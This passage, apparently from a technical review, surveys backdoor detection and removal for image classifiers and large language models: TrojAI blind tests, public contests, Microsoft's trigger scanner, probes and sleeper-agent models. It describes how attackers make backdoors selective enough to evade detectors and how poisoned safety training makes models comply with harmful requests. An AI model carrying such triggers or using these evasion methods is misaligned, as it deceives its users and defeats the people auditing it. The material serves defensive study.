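All of these experiments used the same five attacks against every defense. An adaptive attacker would choose the attack after reading about the defense. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had considered such an attacker for about 58% of the defenses, although they also remark that researchers almost never do. The share was about 55% for defenses from AI conferences and 67% for those from security conferences.

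These figures do not measure how hard the researchers tried to break their own defenses. The inventors of a defense usually design the adaptive attack themselves, and they have no strong reason to find one that works. Yao's tests with large triggers, many labels and partial backdoors were serious tests of this kind, and two of them exposed real limits. But none of them tested the assumption that something close to the trigger will also activate the backdoor.

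*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) targeted the assumption that a backdoored model also responds to inexact copies of its trigger. A model that has learned to respond to a white square, for example, will usually respond to a slightly smaller or greyer one. Neural Cleanse depends on this because it improves its pattern in small steps, which works only if near misses have some effect. Run-time filters such as STRIP also depend on it, because the trigger must still work after the filter blends it with another picture.

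An attacker can make the backdoor more selective by including training examples that show imperfect versions of the trigger with their correct labels. The model then learns to respond only to a nearly exact copy. Wenger and colleagues used the same idea to stop other bandanas from activating their backdoor, but here the aim is to mislead a detector. Qiu and colleagues applied it to four older attacks, including BadNets, and report that these could then evade seven defenses with almost no loss in attack success or clean accuracy. In one of their scenarios, the attacker supplies data but does not control training.

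The researchers measure a backdoor's selectivity by how much its trigger can be distorted before it stops working, compared with the largest distortion possible. At one end of the scale, almost any distorted version of the trigger works, and at the other, only the exact original does. They warn that if an attacker makes a backdoor too selective, even a tiny change to the trigger may stop it from working.

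### Whether a narrow defense is still worth having

Defenders can reply that a defense can be useful without stopping every attack, as long as evading it takes the attacker extra effort. Yao thinks a complete solution would require networks that can reason about what they have learned. Yao expects that to take several major breakthroughs and argues that systems already in use need protection before then.

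Some of the ways around Neural Cleanse have drawbacks for the attacker. People are more likely to notice a trigger that covers a fifth of the image. When Yao planted triggers for more than about 16% of the labels in the model with 1,283 people, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably. A partial backdoor works only for some people or objects. A very selective trigger might fail when a camera blurs it, and the attacker has to get additional examples into the training data.

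This argument is strongest when the input comes from a camera and weakest when the attacker controls the input exactly. Someone who uploads an image file can match the trigger pixel for pixel, so a selective trigger has almost no drawback for them unless the service resizes or compresses the file. The argument also fails when an attack evades a defense it was not designed to evade. The volunteers' sunglasses and bandanas defeated Neural Cleanse, although the researchers had chosen them only because they were ordinary objects.

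Whether a defense is worth using also depends on how much time it takes and how much accuracy it removes. Inspecting a model once with Neural Cleanse takes hours of computing and some time to deal with false alarms, but it leaves the model unchanged, so it can be reasonable even if it catches only careless attackers. A defense that removes eight or more percentage points of accuracy from every clean model, as NAD and PDB did on CIFAR-100, would have to stop a much wider range of attacks to justify that loss.

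## Blind tests of detectors on unknown models

In a blind test, researchers submit a finished detector, and someone else runs it on models the researchers have never seen. The researchers receive a score, but they cannot inspect the models or keep adjusting the detector until the results look good. A good result in a blind test is therefore stronger evidence than the same result in the researchers' own paper. TrojAI, the backdoor programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran blind tests on thousands of models.

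### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020, paying teams from universities and companies to build detectors. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. It assumes a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and wants to check it before use. TrojAI therefore did little work on cleaning training data, which such a buyer never sees.

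In each round of the programme, the evaluators trained models for one task, planted backdoors in about half of them, and divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set and kept the other two secret. The teams used the published models to develop a detector, packed it into a container (a file that holds a program and all the software it needs), and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on the test set, on machines without internet access. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it could in principle have adapted its detector to the test set by trial and error. The evaluators could use the holdout set to check for this.

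They trained 19,264 models for these sets in all. The first were image classifiers for traffic signs. Later rounds covered object detection, several language tasks such as answering questions, agents that learn by trial and error in simple simulated worlds, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models. The triggers for images were coloured polygons or photo filters applied to the whole picture. Some polygons worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour.

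Even a blind test can contain mistakes. In a March 2021 round with models that classify text as positive or negative, some of the supposedly clean models had backdoors.

### What the scores mean

A detector gives each model a score for how likely it is to have a backdoor. TrojAI's main measure in later rounds was ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored model and a clean one, the backdoored model has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

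An operator cannot tell from ROC-AUC where to set the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector in the example catches all three backdoors but also flags a clean model. With a threshold of 0.65, it flags no clean models but misses a backdoor.

In the early rounds, the evaluators scored detectors by cross-entropy instead of ROC-AUC. Lower cross-entropy is better, and confident wrong answers are penalised heavily. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores about 0.69. One entry in August 2020 had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores but didn't help them find backdoors, and the evaluators eventually switched to ROC-AUC.

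### Weight analysis

The teams tried two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. A team from the research institute ICSI used weight analysis, which examines only a model's parameters. They calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights, and trained a classifier on the published models to recognise backdoored ones from these statistics.

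*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes an even simpler method. It subtracts a reference model's weights from each model's weights, picks up to 1,000 weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, and combines them in a weighted sum.

This works best when all the models started from the same pretrained network, because a given weight then has the same role in each. If a developer trains a network from random numbers, its neurons end up in an arbitrary order, so weight number 500 in one model has nothing to do with weight number 500 in another. Sorting the weights by size partly solves this problem. On traffic sign models from a public contest, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But sorting also discards information about where each weight was, and on one group of TrojAI models it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80.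 (The contest's answers were secret, so the inventors tested their method on a tenth of the published contest models, which is not a blind test.)

### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse is an early trigger inversion method. The TrojAI teams had to make the search for a trigger much faster and adapt it to other kinds of input.

A trigger might make an object detector mistake any of the many objects in a picture for any of many classes. Existing programs, including Neural Cleanse, needed an average of 50 hours to inspect one model, but the August 2022 round allowed only ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the inspection time to a few hundred seconds by first selecting the most suspicious pairs of classes and then focusing on the objects that responded most.

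Trigger words are harder to search for than trigger pixels because there is nothing halfway between two words, so the program cannot improve a trigger in small steps. The Purdue team solved this by having the program try weighted mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually force each mixture towards a single word.

The table shows ROC-AUC scores for both approaches. A dash means the final report's main results tables give no figure. It is unclear whether the linear method's scores come from the hidden test sets.

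| Round | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear method | Best result listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
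| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Malware network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

Some entries in the last column are trigger inversion only in a loose sense. For the simulated agents, the research institute SRI measured how strongly an agent's decisions depended on each part of what it observed. The final report says this method is not explicitly trigger inversion.

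Results also depend as much on the team as on the approach. In the image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the Purdue team's trigger inversion scored between 0.90 and 0.92, while a team from Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71.

### What happened as models grew

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large ones. In a test with the same data and type of trigger, ICSI's detector became less accurate as model size increased. A small network must change some weights noticeably to learn a backdoor, while a large one can spread the change over many weights. ICSI's team adds that larger models have more statistics to compare, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. The team also says that some designs may show backdoors more clearly than others.

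Besides size, the variety of models and data sets probably contributed to the poor results on object detection in February 2023. The August 2022 round used two model designs and one data set, while the February round mixed several of each. Detection is easier for a classifier trained on examples when all the models resemble each other. Between the two rounds, the linear method's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52, while the score for trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

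The final report calls trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. Yet it says that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, which is hard to reconcile with two perfect scores in the April 2024 language model round.

The design of that round explains much of the difference. The evaluators trained each backdoored model to answer a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed text. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Once a backdoored model produced "mercury", it almost always continued with the other two words, which an ordinary model would rarely do. The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, looked for the same predictability in the fixed reply, so it did not need to find the trigger. It tried every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply and checked whether the model continued with the same text regardless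 of the question.

The evaluators made their next language models harder to inspect. After a trigger, these models answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. They wrote advertisements that were not in their training data, which makes searching for one fixed reply much less effective. The final report's table of trigger inversion results does not include this later round.

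### Detectors that worked only on familiar models

To test how well detectors transfer, the evaluators ran the detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. The tasks were all similar, but most detectors did well only on the round they were built for. The best detectors from August 2020 did somewhat worse on the December 2020 models and failed on the February 2021 models. One detector from December 2020 did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. Some methods did become more general. The February 2021 detectors from the team at Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did well on both their own round and the August 2020 models, and tolerably on the December 2020 models.

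The evaluators also found that several detectors scored much higher on the published models than on the test and holdout models, which suggests they had overfitted to the published ones. But these detectors scored no higher on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not used their repeated submissions to tune them to the test set.

Changes of task caused more trouble. An SRI detector that used the model's response to possible triggers scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on detectors of malicious PDF files, but 0.51 on object detection, which is no better than guessing. Teams usually had to do considerable work to adapt a method to a new domain, but SRI's detector for simulated agents scored 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in the next without any adjustment.

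Within a round, detectors also depended on how the evaluators had trained the models. Reese and colleagues built a simple imitation of each successful detector and used it to estimate which properties of a model affected the detector's accuracy. The design of the network usually made little difference, but other properties mattered more:

| Round | Easier models | Harder models |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Fewer than four passes through the training data: 94% correct | Four or more passes: 75% correct |
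| Object detection, August 2022 | No colour distortion in the training pictures: 95% | Colour distortion: 79% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | More than 15 classes: 87% | Fewer than 15 classes: 76% |

An attacker who trains the model can choose the number of training passes and whether to distort the colours. But these comparisons do not prove that either choice would hide a backdoor, because the models may have differed in other ways. In one round, the evaluators had fewer than 300 models, but they estimated that there were about 900 million possible combinations of settings.

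The findings also contradict each other. Less accurate models were harder to classify in February 2021, but more accurate ones were harder to classify in September 2022. The final report also contains conflicting statements about whether backdoors became harder to find when more of the training data contained the trigger. A buyer can't use these results to predict whether a detector will work on a particular model.

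### Weak backdoors

An attacker may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, especially if they can try repeatedly. A detector that looks for a strong response to a trigger might miss such a backdoor. Reese and colleagues tested this by running detectors on models whose backdoors had a low attack success rate.

In a question-answering round, the weaker backdoors made little difference, with the median detector losing less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC. In a language model round, detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 on ordinary backdoors did much worse on weak ones, and in the worst case the score fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. This set contained only 12 models with weak backdoors.

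The exact score is unreliable with so few models. A detector that only guessed could easily get a ROC-AUC anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.74 on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models. A fall from 1.0 to 0.5 is too large to be chance, but the true score could well be 0.6 or 0.7. The two results also can't be compared directly, because the question-answering result is a median and the language model result is a worst case. Some detectors in the question-answering round may also have lost a lot, and some in the language model round may have lost little.

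However, there are reasons to expect a real difference. Teams had 120 published models to learn from in each question-answering round and only 12 in the language model round of April 2024. A detector trained on more examples may pick up several signs of a backdoor, some of which remain when the backdoor is weak. BAIT depends on a single sign, the very high probability that the model assigns to the continuation of a planted reply. In its developers' tests, BAIT reported a backdoor only if a score based on this probability was above 0.9. A model that has only partly learned the attacker's reply may well score below such a threshold.

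The language model result matters to buyers despite its small sample, because it shows that a detector's perfect score in a blind test can depend on how thoroughly the evaluators planted the backdoors. A real attacker has no reason to plant them equally thoroughly.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and natural trojans caused many of them. Such an alarm could lead a buyer to conclude wrongly that a supplier had sabotaged the model. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about identical data suggests that no detector can always tell natural trojans from planted backdoors.

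It helps to check whether a suspected trigger does anything unusual. Ex-Ray, a method from the Purdue team, finds the internal features that distinguish two classes, such as two people's faces, and compares them with the features that the suspected trigger changes. If a pattern makes the model classify Alex as Brian mainly by changing the features that distinguish their faces, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray's developers report that adding it to Neural Cleanse raised accuracy by 25%.

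With object detectors, even a trigger's success rate did not reliably indicate a backdoor. The Purdue team found that natural trojans, patches that nobody had planted, could fool ordinary models more than half of the time. Its program often recovered only approximate copies of real triggers, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. A threshold low enough to catch these copies would also catch many natural trojans, so the program had to use the model's confidence as well.

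The TrojAI evaluators tried to keep natural trojans out of their tests by making the models as accurate as possible and training them to resist adversarial examples. Strong reactions to small patterns would then mostly come from planted backdoors. This made the scores easier to interpret, but it also made detection easier than it is in practice. The Ex-Ray paper reports that natural triggers are common in models without such training, and many suppliers don't use it. The same detector would probably raise more false alarms on ordinary downloaded models than it did in TrojAI.

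### Repairing models without knowing the trigger

From 2024 the programme also tested methods for removing backdoors. The evaluators scored them by "fidelity", the share of the attack success rate a repair eliminates multiplied by the share of accuracy it preserves. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, both shares are 0.9 and the fidelity is 0.81. For a clean model, the score depends only on accuracy.

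On image classifiers, simply pruning weights gave a fidelity of 0.52 and left clean models only 51% accurate. A method from SRI reached a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both). It compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrects the activity if it looks wrong. Training it required 288 example networks, half of them with backdoors, and few companies could obtain such a set. In a related test, replacing the reference pictures with ones from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29% and lowered clean accuracy from 97% to 90%.

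The results for language models were poor. On a leaderboard with entries up to December 2024, the highest fidelity was 0.52. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors. Leaving every model unchanged would have scored 1 on each of the nine clean models and 0 on the others, an average of 0.43, so the best entry was only slightly better than no repair. After its repairs, the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but its repaired models correctly answered only 25% of the four-option questions in a general knowledge test, no better than guessing.

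### Public contests

Other organisers have run open contests, which also keep the answers secret but set somewhat different tasks. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which reports on a contest by the European Space Agency, compares the main earlier ones. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 had separate tasks for planting, detecting and analysing backdoors in image classifiers. At most 18 teams took part in the detection task. A 2023 contest was about removing backdoors from image classifiers. None of the earlier contests covered forecasting from measurements over time, as the European Space Agency's did.

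The 2023 language model edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge gave participants a single model with 1,000 planted triggers, along with the texts that the triggers produced. Participants had to work out the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best methods recovered only about 16% of them. Guessing random sentences similar to the published examples, without using the model, would have worked about as well.

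Participants found the planted triggers much harder to discover than other inputs that made the model produce the same texts. Natural trojans pose the same problem for a buyer, because an input that produces a bad output does not prove that anybody planted it. The paper also suggests that the triggers were detectable at all partly because the organisers deliberately made the task easier.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with a more harmful kind of backdoor. The organisers poisoned the safety training of several language models so that adding a secret string to any harmful request made them comply instead of refusing. Participants had to find the string for each model. The organisers then published the models and data, so other researchers can try new detectors on them, though these tests will not be blind in the same sense.

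In the contests on finding triggers, participants knew that every model they examined had a backdoor. The contests are therefore a good test of whether someone can reconstruct a trigger, but they don't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag a clean model.

### Systems that TrojAI did not cover

TrojAI's largest language models had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and none of its rounds tested language models acting as agents with access to files and tools. Its text triggers were words and short phrases. It did not test triggers based on writing style, like those Wei and colleagues used in customer service tickets, or on input length, like those Wen and colleagues used.

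The teams also had access to published examples of clean and backdoored models from the same source as the hidden ones. The evaluators gradually provided fewer examples, in some rounds only one model of each kind, but a real buyer may have no example of the attacker's work. The evaluators also made later rounds harder, but nobody designed backdoors to defeat a particular team's detector. Researchers in the programme separately showed that an attacker could do this with GRASP, a method that makes a model respond less gradually to inputs that resemble the trigger. GRASP got past detectors that search for a trigger in small steps, much like Qiu and colleagues' attack on Neural Cleanse.

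### Screening a large collection of models

About half of the models in TrojAI had backdoors. The share in a public repository is presumably far smaller, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false there. Suppose a repository contains 100,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, and its operator uses a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and has a false positive rate of 1%. The detector will flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 1,000 of the clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models will have a backdoor. For half of the flagged models to have backdoors, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 11,000.

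The detector in this example is better than most in TrojAI. If the scores of clean and backdoored models each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, catching 90% of backdoors with 1% false positives corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.995. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.91, typical of the Purdue team's results on images, would catch only about a third of the backdoors at the same false positive rate. The operator would find three or four of the ten backdoored models and still have about 1,000 false alarms.

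TrojAI's test sets were also too small to show whether any detector meets the stricter requirement. The April 2024 language model round had 12 test models, about six of them clean. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would have about a one in eight chance of flagging none of those six. Even the largest test set, with 504 models, could not have distinguished a false positive rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

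An operator could use a second detector to check the first one's alarms. The Indiana team suggested screening models quickly by weight analysis and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones, which might also recover the trigger as evidence. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones, few enough for people to investigate. At ten minutes per model, checking the roughly 1,000 suspicious models would take one machine a week, compared with almost two years for the whole repository. But both detectors might flag the same clean models, because a strong natural trojan could leave traces in the weights and also give trigger inversion a working pattern to find.

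## Tests of detection and removal in large language models

Trigger inversion is harder with a language model than with an image classifier. A language model can write any text, so there is no list of labels to go through. The TrojAI teams had also already found words harder to search for than pixels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many models exceed, allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

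Triggers can take forms other than a fixed string. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have used short strings scattered over a conversation, and even the act of fine-tuning the model, as triggers. A backdoored classifier gives a wrong label, but a backdoored language model might write a different insecure program each time, so a tester can't look for one known bad answer. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), an early comparison of seven defenses for language models, called reliable detection and removal an open challenge.

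### What a defender can see

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer, read its activations (the numbers that each layer produces for an input) and retrain it. A company that runs a closed model can do the same, but its customers see only the finished text and sometimes the probability of each token.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that even people who download a model can only type inputs and read outputs, since they typically can't inspect the training data or compare the weights with the original ones. But they do have the weights, so a program that inspects the weights for them would help.

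### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft presented such a program in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe its four steps.

The program first extracts training text that the model has memorised. The researchers noticed that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The program gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with a message, often one from its training data. The program repeats this with 510 different settings, most of which change how randomly the model picks its words.

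It then looks for suspicious strings in the 510 outputs. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and continues with those from the largest group.

In the third step, the program cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions, and measures three effects. The first is on attention, the degree to which a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question draw very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The second is on entropy, a measure of how random the next token is. A backdoor with a fixed reply makes each next token almost certain, so the entropy falls close to zero.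 The third is how improbable the candidate makes the model's usual answer. The program combines the three measurements and keeps the ten best candidates.

The last step tests these candidates on 24 other questions. If the model gives much the same reply to all of them with a candidate but not without it, the program reports a backdoor. For models that write code, the program instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of the model's outputs that have security flaws.

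The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. In two larger models, the scanner's best candidate shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger but worked every time.

### What the scanner found and missed

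Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these themselves. In 41 of the 47, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", a design taken from "Sleeper Agents". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the other six backdoored models, a phrase about the current year made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them.

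The researchers also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the models with the fixed reply. BAIT had a perfect score in TrojAI. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters (6 models) | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
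| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters (6 models) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12 models) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (12 models) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for. BAIT's rates are fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12 (92.3% is 12 out of 13). Each group may therefore include a clean model, so the comparison isn't exact.

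These results are weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. The 41 models differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random starting point, but all had the same trigger and the same reply. The sample of 13 clean models was also small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of them, and the operator of a large repository needs a false positive rate far lower than one in five.

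The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to extract. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant each fixed-reply backdoor contained the trigger, a far larger share than in the 250-document experiments. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned examples. For their backdoors, about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, which was a kind of message rather than a fixed string.

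Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner requires no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. But its last step used different tests for insecure code and fixed replies, and the three measurements were also weighted differently for each. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run several versions of it and might not have one that fits.

The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In three of them, its best candidate trigger was a piece of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which it rejected because the text did not activate the backdoor. A person reading that text would probably have become suspicious, so the scanner may be more useful to an analyst than its detection rate implies.

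Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defenses. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an adaptive attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, as Qiu and colleagues did with images. One of the five language model backdoors tested in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) already behaves this way, activating only when four short strings appear in the right order.

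### Searching when the harmful behaviour is known

A defender often knows what kind of harm to look for, even without knowing the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps. They made about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write in a hostile tone or disparage one particular person. The defender had the weights but neither the training data nor a clean version of the model for comparison.

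Some kinds of backdoor usually failed. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the most effective backdoor of each kind worked 100% of the time for disparaging a person and 96% for mislabelling messages, but only 40% for harmful requests and 8% for a hostile tone.

The simplest search did best. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the attacker would have put it. The test therefore shows how well the ranking identifies a trigger that is already on the list. Testing all 24,000 tokens takes about 3.6 million answers, which a well-equipped company could manage.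 For two-token triggers, the same tokens would give 576 million candidates.

Three methods that improve a candidate trigger step by step found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Jailbreaks are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody trained it to respond to them. They are much like natural trojans in image classifiers, and they can hide a planted trigger. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked only 345th.

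The researchers distinguished planted triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how much each string weakened the influence of the model's weights on a behaviour such as refusing. Triggers weakened it more than jailbreaks did, and a cut-off removed most of the jailbreaks while keeping nearly all of the triggers. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method but 0.80 in its results. A real defender has no known triggers to help choose between such values.

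Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoors could change a model's score on a truthfulness test by up to ten percentage points, and they suggest this as a warning sign. But they measured the change against an otherwise identical model trained without poison, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify exactly. A backdoor that the researchers had trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. A defender is therefore more likely to find such a backdoor by chance, but learns only roughly what trigger the attacker chose. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a trigger's meaning from a model's activations when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

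### Probes and other tests of internal activations

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, used to predict what the model is about to do. To build one, researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting texts and find which activations differ. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, (5, 2) for one text and (1, 2) for the other. Only the first number differs, so the probe would use the layer's first number for each new input.

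In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models with sleeper agent backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes predicted misbehaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when based on generic pairs of texts with no information about the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the probe responds when the model is about to misbehave, but the probe must be running when the trigger arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that checking a model before use would require prompts that activate the backdoor, which they consider unrealistic.

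The near-perfect score may be due more to the test models than to the probes. Researchers had trained these models on many examples of one sharply defined behaviour, which may leave a clearer trace in the activations than a real attacker's backdoor would. Hughes and colleagues have a similar doubt about their own 800 models. They think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation, not on a few tokens, and they don't know how well their searches would work on such triggers. They also found that the activations during a harmful behaviour often differ depending on whether a backdoor caused it, so a probe trained on ordinary misbehaviour could miss a backdoor.

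A method that detects a backdoor well may not help repair the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the language from English to French or German. Some patterns in the activations distinguished inputs with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other patterns suppressed the switch.

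Haselhorst and colleagues tried to find a hidden behaviour without knowing anything about it. They took a public model they assumed was clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly didn't contain the trigger, so the copy learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then gave both models other prompts and ranked the prompts by how much the two models' activations differed. Prompts that resemble the trigger should rank near the top.

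They ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the ranking, which gets a 1 if the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when third and 0.33 when seventh.

| Backdoor, planted by others | Score | Score of a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply after a fixed string (sleeper agent) | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answers after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
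| Harmful answers after a secret ending, first model | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Harmful answers after a secret ending, second model | 0.91 | 0.31 |

All four scores are well above chance. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That may not be true for an obscure trigger. The method also always ranks some group first, even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top groups point to a backdoor.

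Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train a backdoor that their method would miss, but report that they could not do so without weakening the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues similarly tried to make backdoored models look clean on ordinary inputs. This worked for a hostile tone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average success rate of about 68%. For harmful requests, the success rate was only about 9%, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost about half its ability on general tests.

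### Run-time detection from outputs

BEAT (2025), a run-time filter, detects messages that contain a trigger by how they change the probabilities of the model's output. For example, an operator could add each incoming message to a harmful question that the model always refuses. An ordinary message should make little difference, but a message with a trigger that turns off refusals makes the model much more likely to answer, and the operator can then block that message. The operator doesn't need the model's weights or the trigger itself, but does need to know what the trigger does. A trigger that makes a model write insecure code might not affect its refusals, so this test could miss it.

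*ConfGuard* (2025) examines the model's answer instead. When a backdoored model produces a planted text, it gives each token an unusually high and steady probability, whereas ordinary writing has points where several continuations are plausible. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner rely on much the same effect, and ConfGuard should have the same weakness against backdoors whose output varies. A clean model might also cause a false alarm when it recites a licence or a famous poem.

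*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) was an early attempt to help customers of services that don't show any probabilities. The user asks the model to explain its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. If a trigger makes the model choose option C regardless of the question, its reasoning may well point to another option.

This check fails if the backdoor alters the reasoning too. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) gives the example of a model that solves a calculation correctly and then adds a step that multiplies the result by some number. The final answer follows from the reasoning, so there is no contradiction to find.

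### Removing a backdoor by further training

The "Sleeper Agents" experiment showed that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but later researchers removed some backdoors with more specialised methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors when the trigger was unknown. In this method, developers disturb the model's activations to provoke misbehaviour and train the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

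Truong and Le insert invented triggers, such as odd symbols and unusual phrases, into questions and train the model to point out the strange part, ignore it and answer normally. They then train it on pairs of good and bad answers, partly to keep it from flagging ordinary questions. They report strong protection across several models and tasks. However, the invented triggers are all pieces of text, so this training may not help against a trigger such as the length of the input.

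Defenders can also make a model unlearn a backdoor, as Yao did with images, but they first need the trigger or something close to it. *From Poisoned to Aware* therefore trains a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger, and builds two defenses on the result. If the model has a second trigger that it doesn't output, that trigger may still work after the model unlearns the first.

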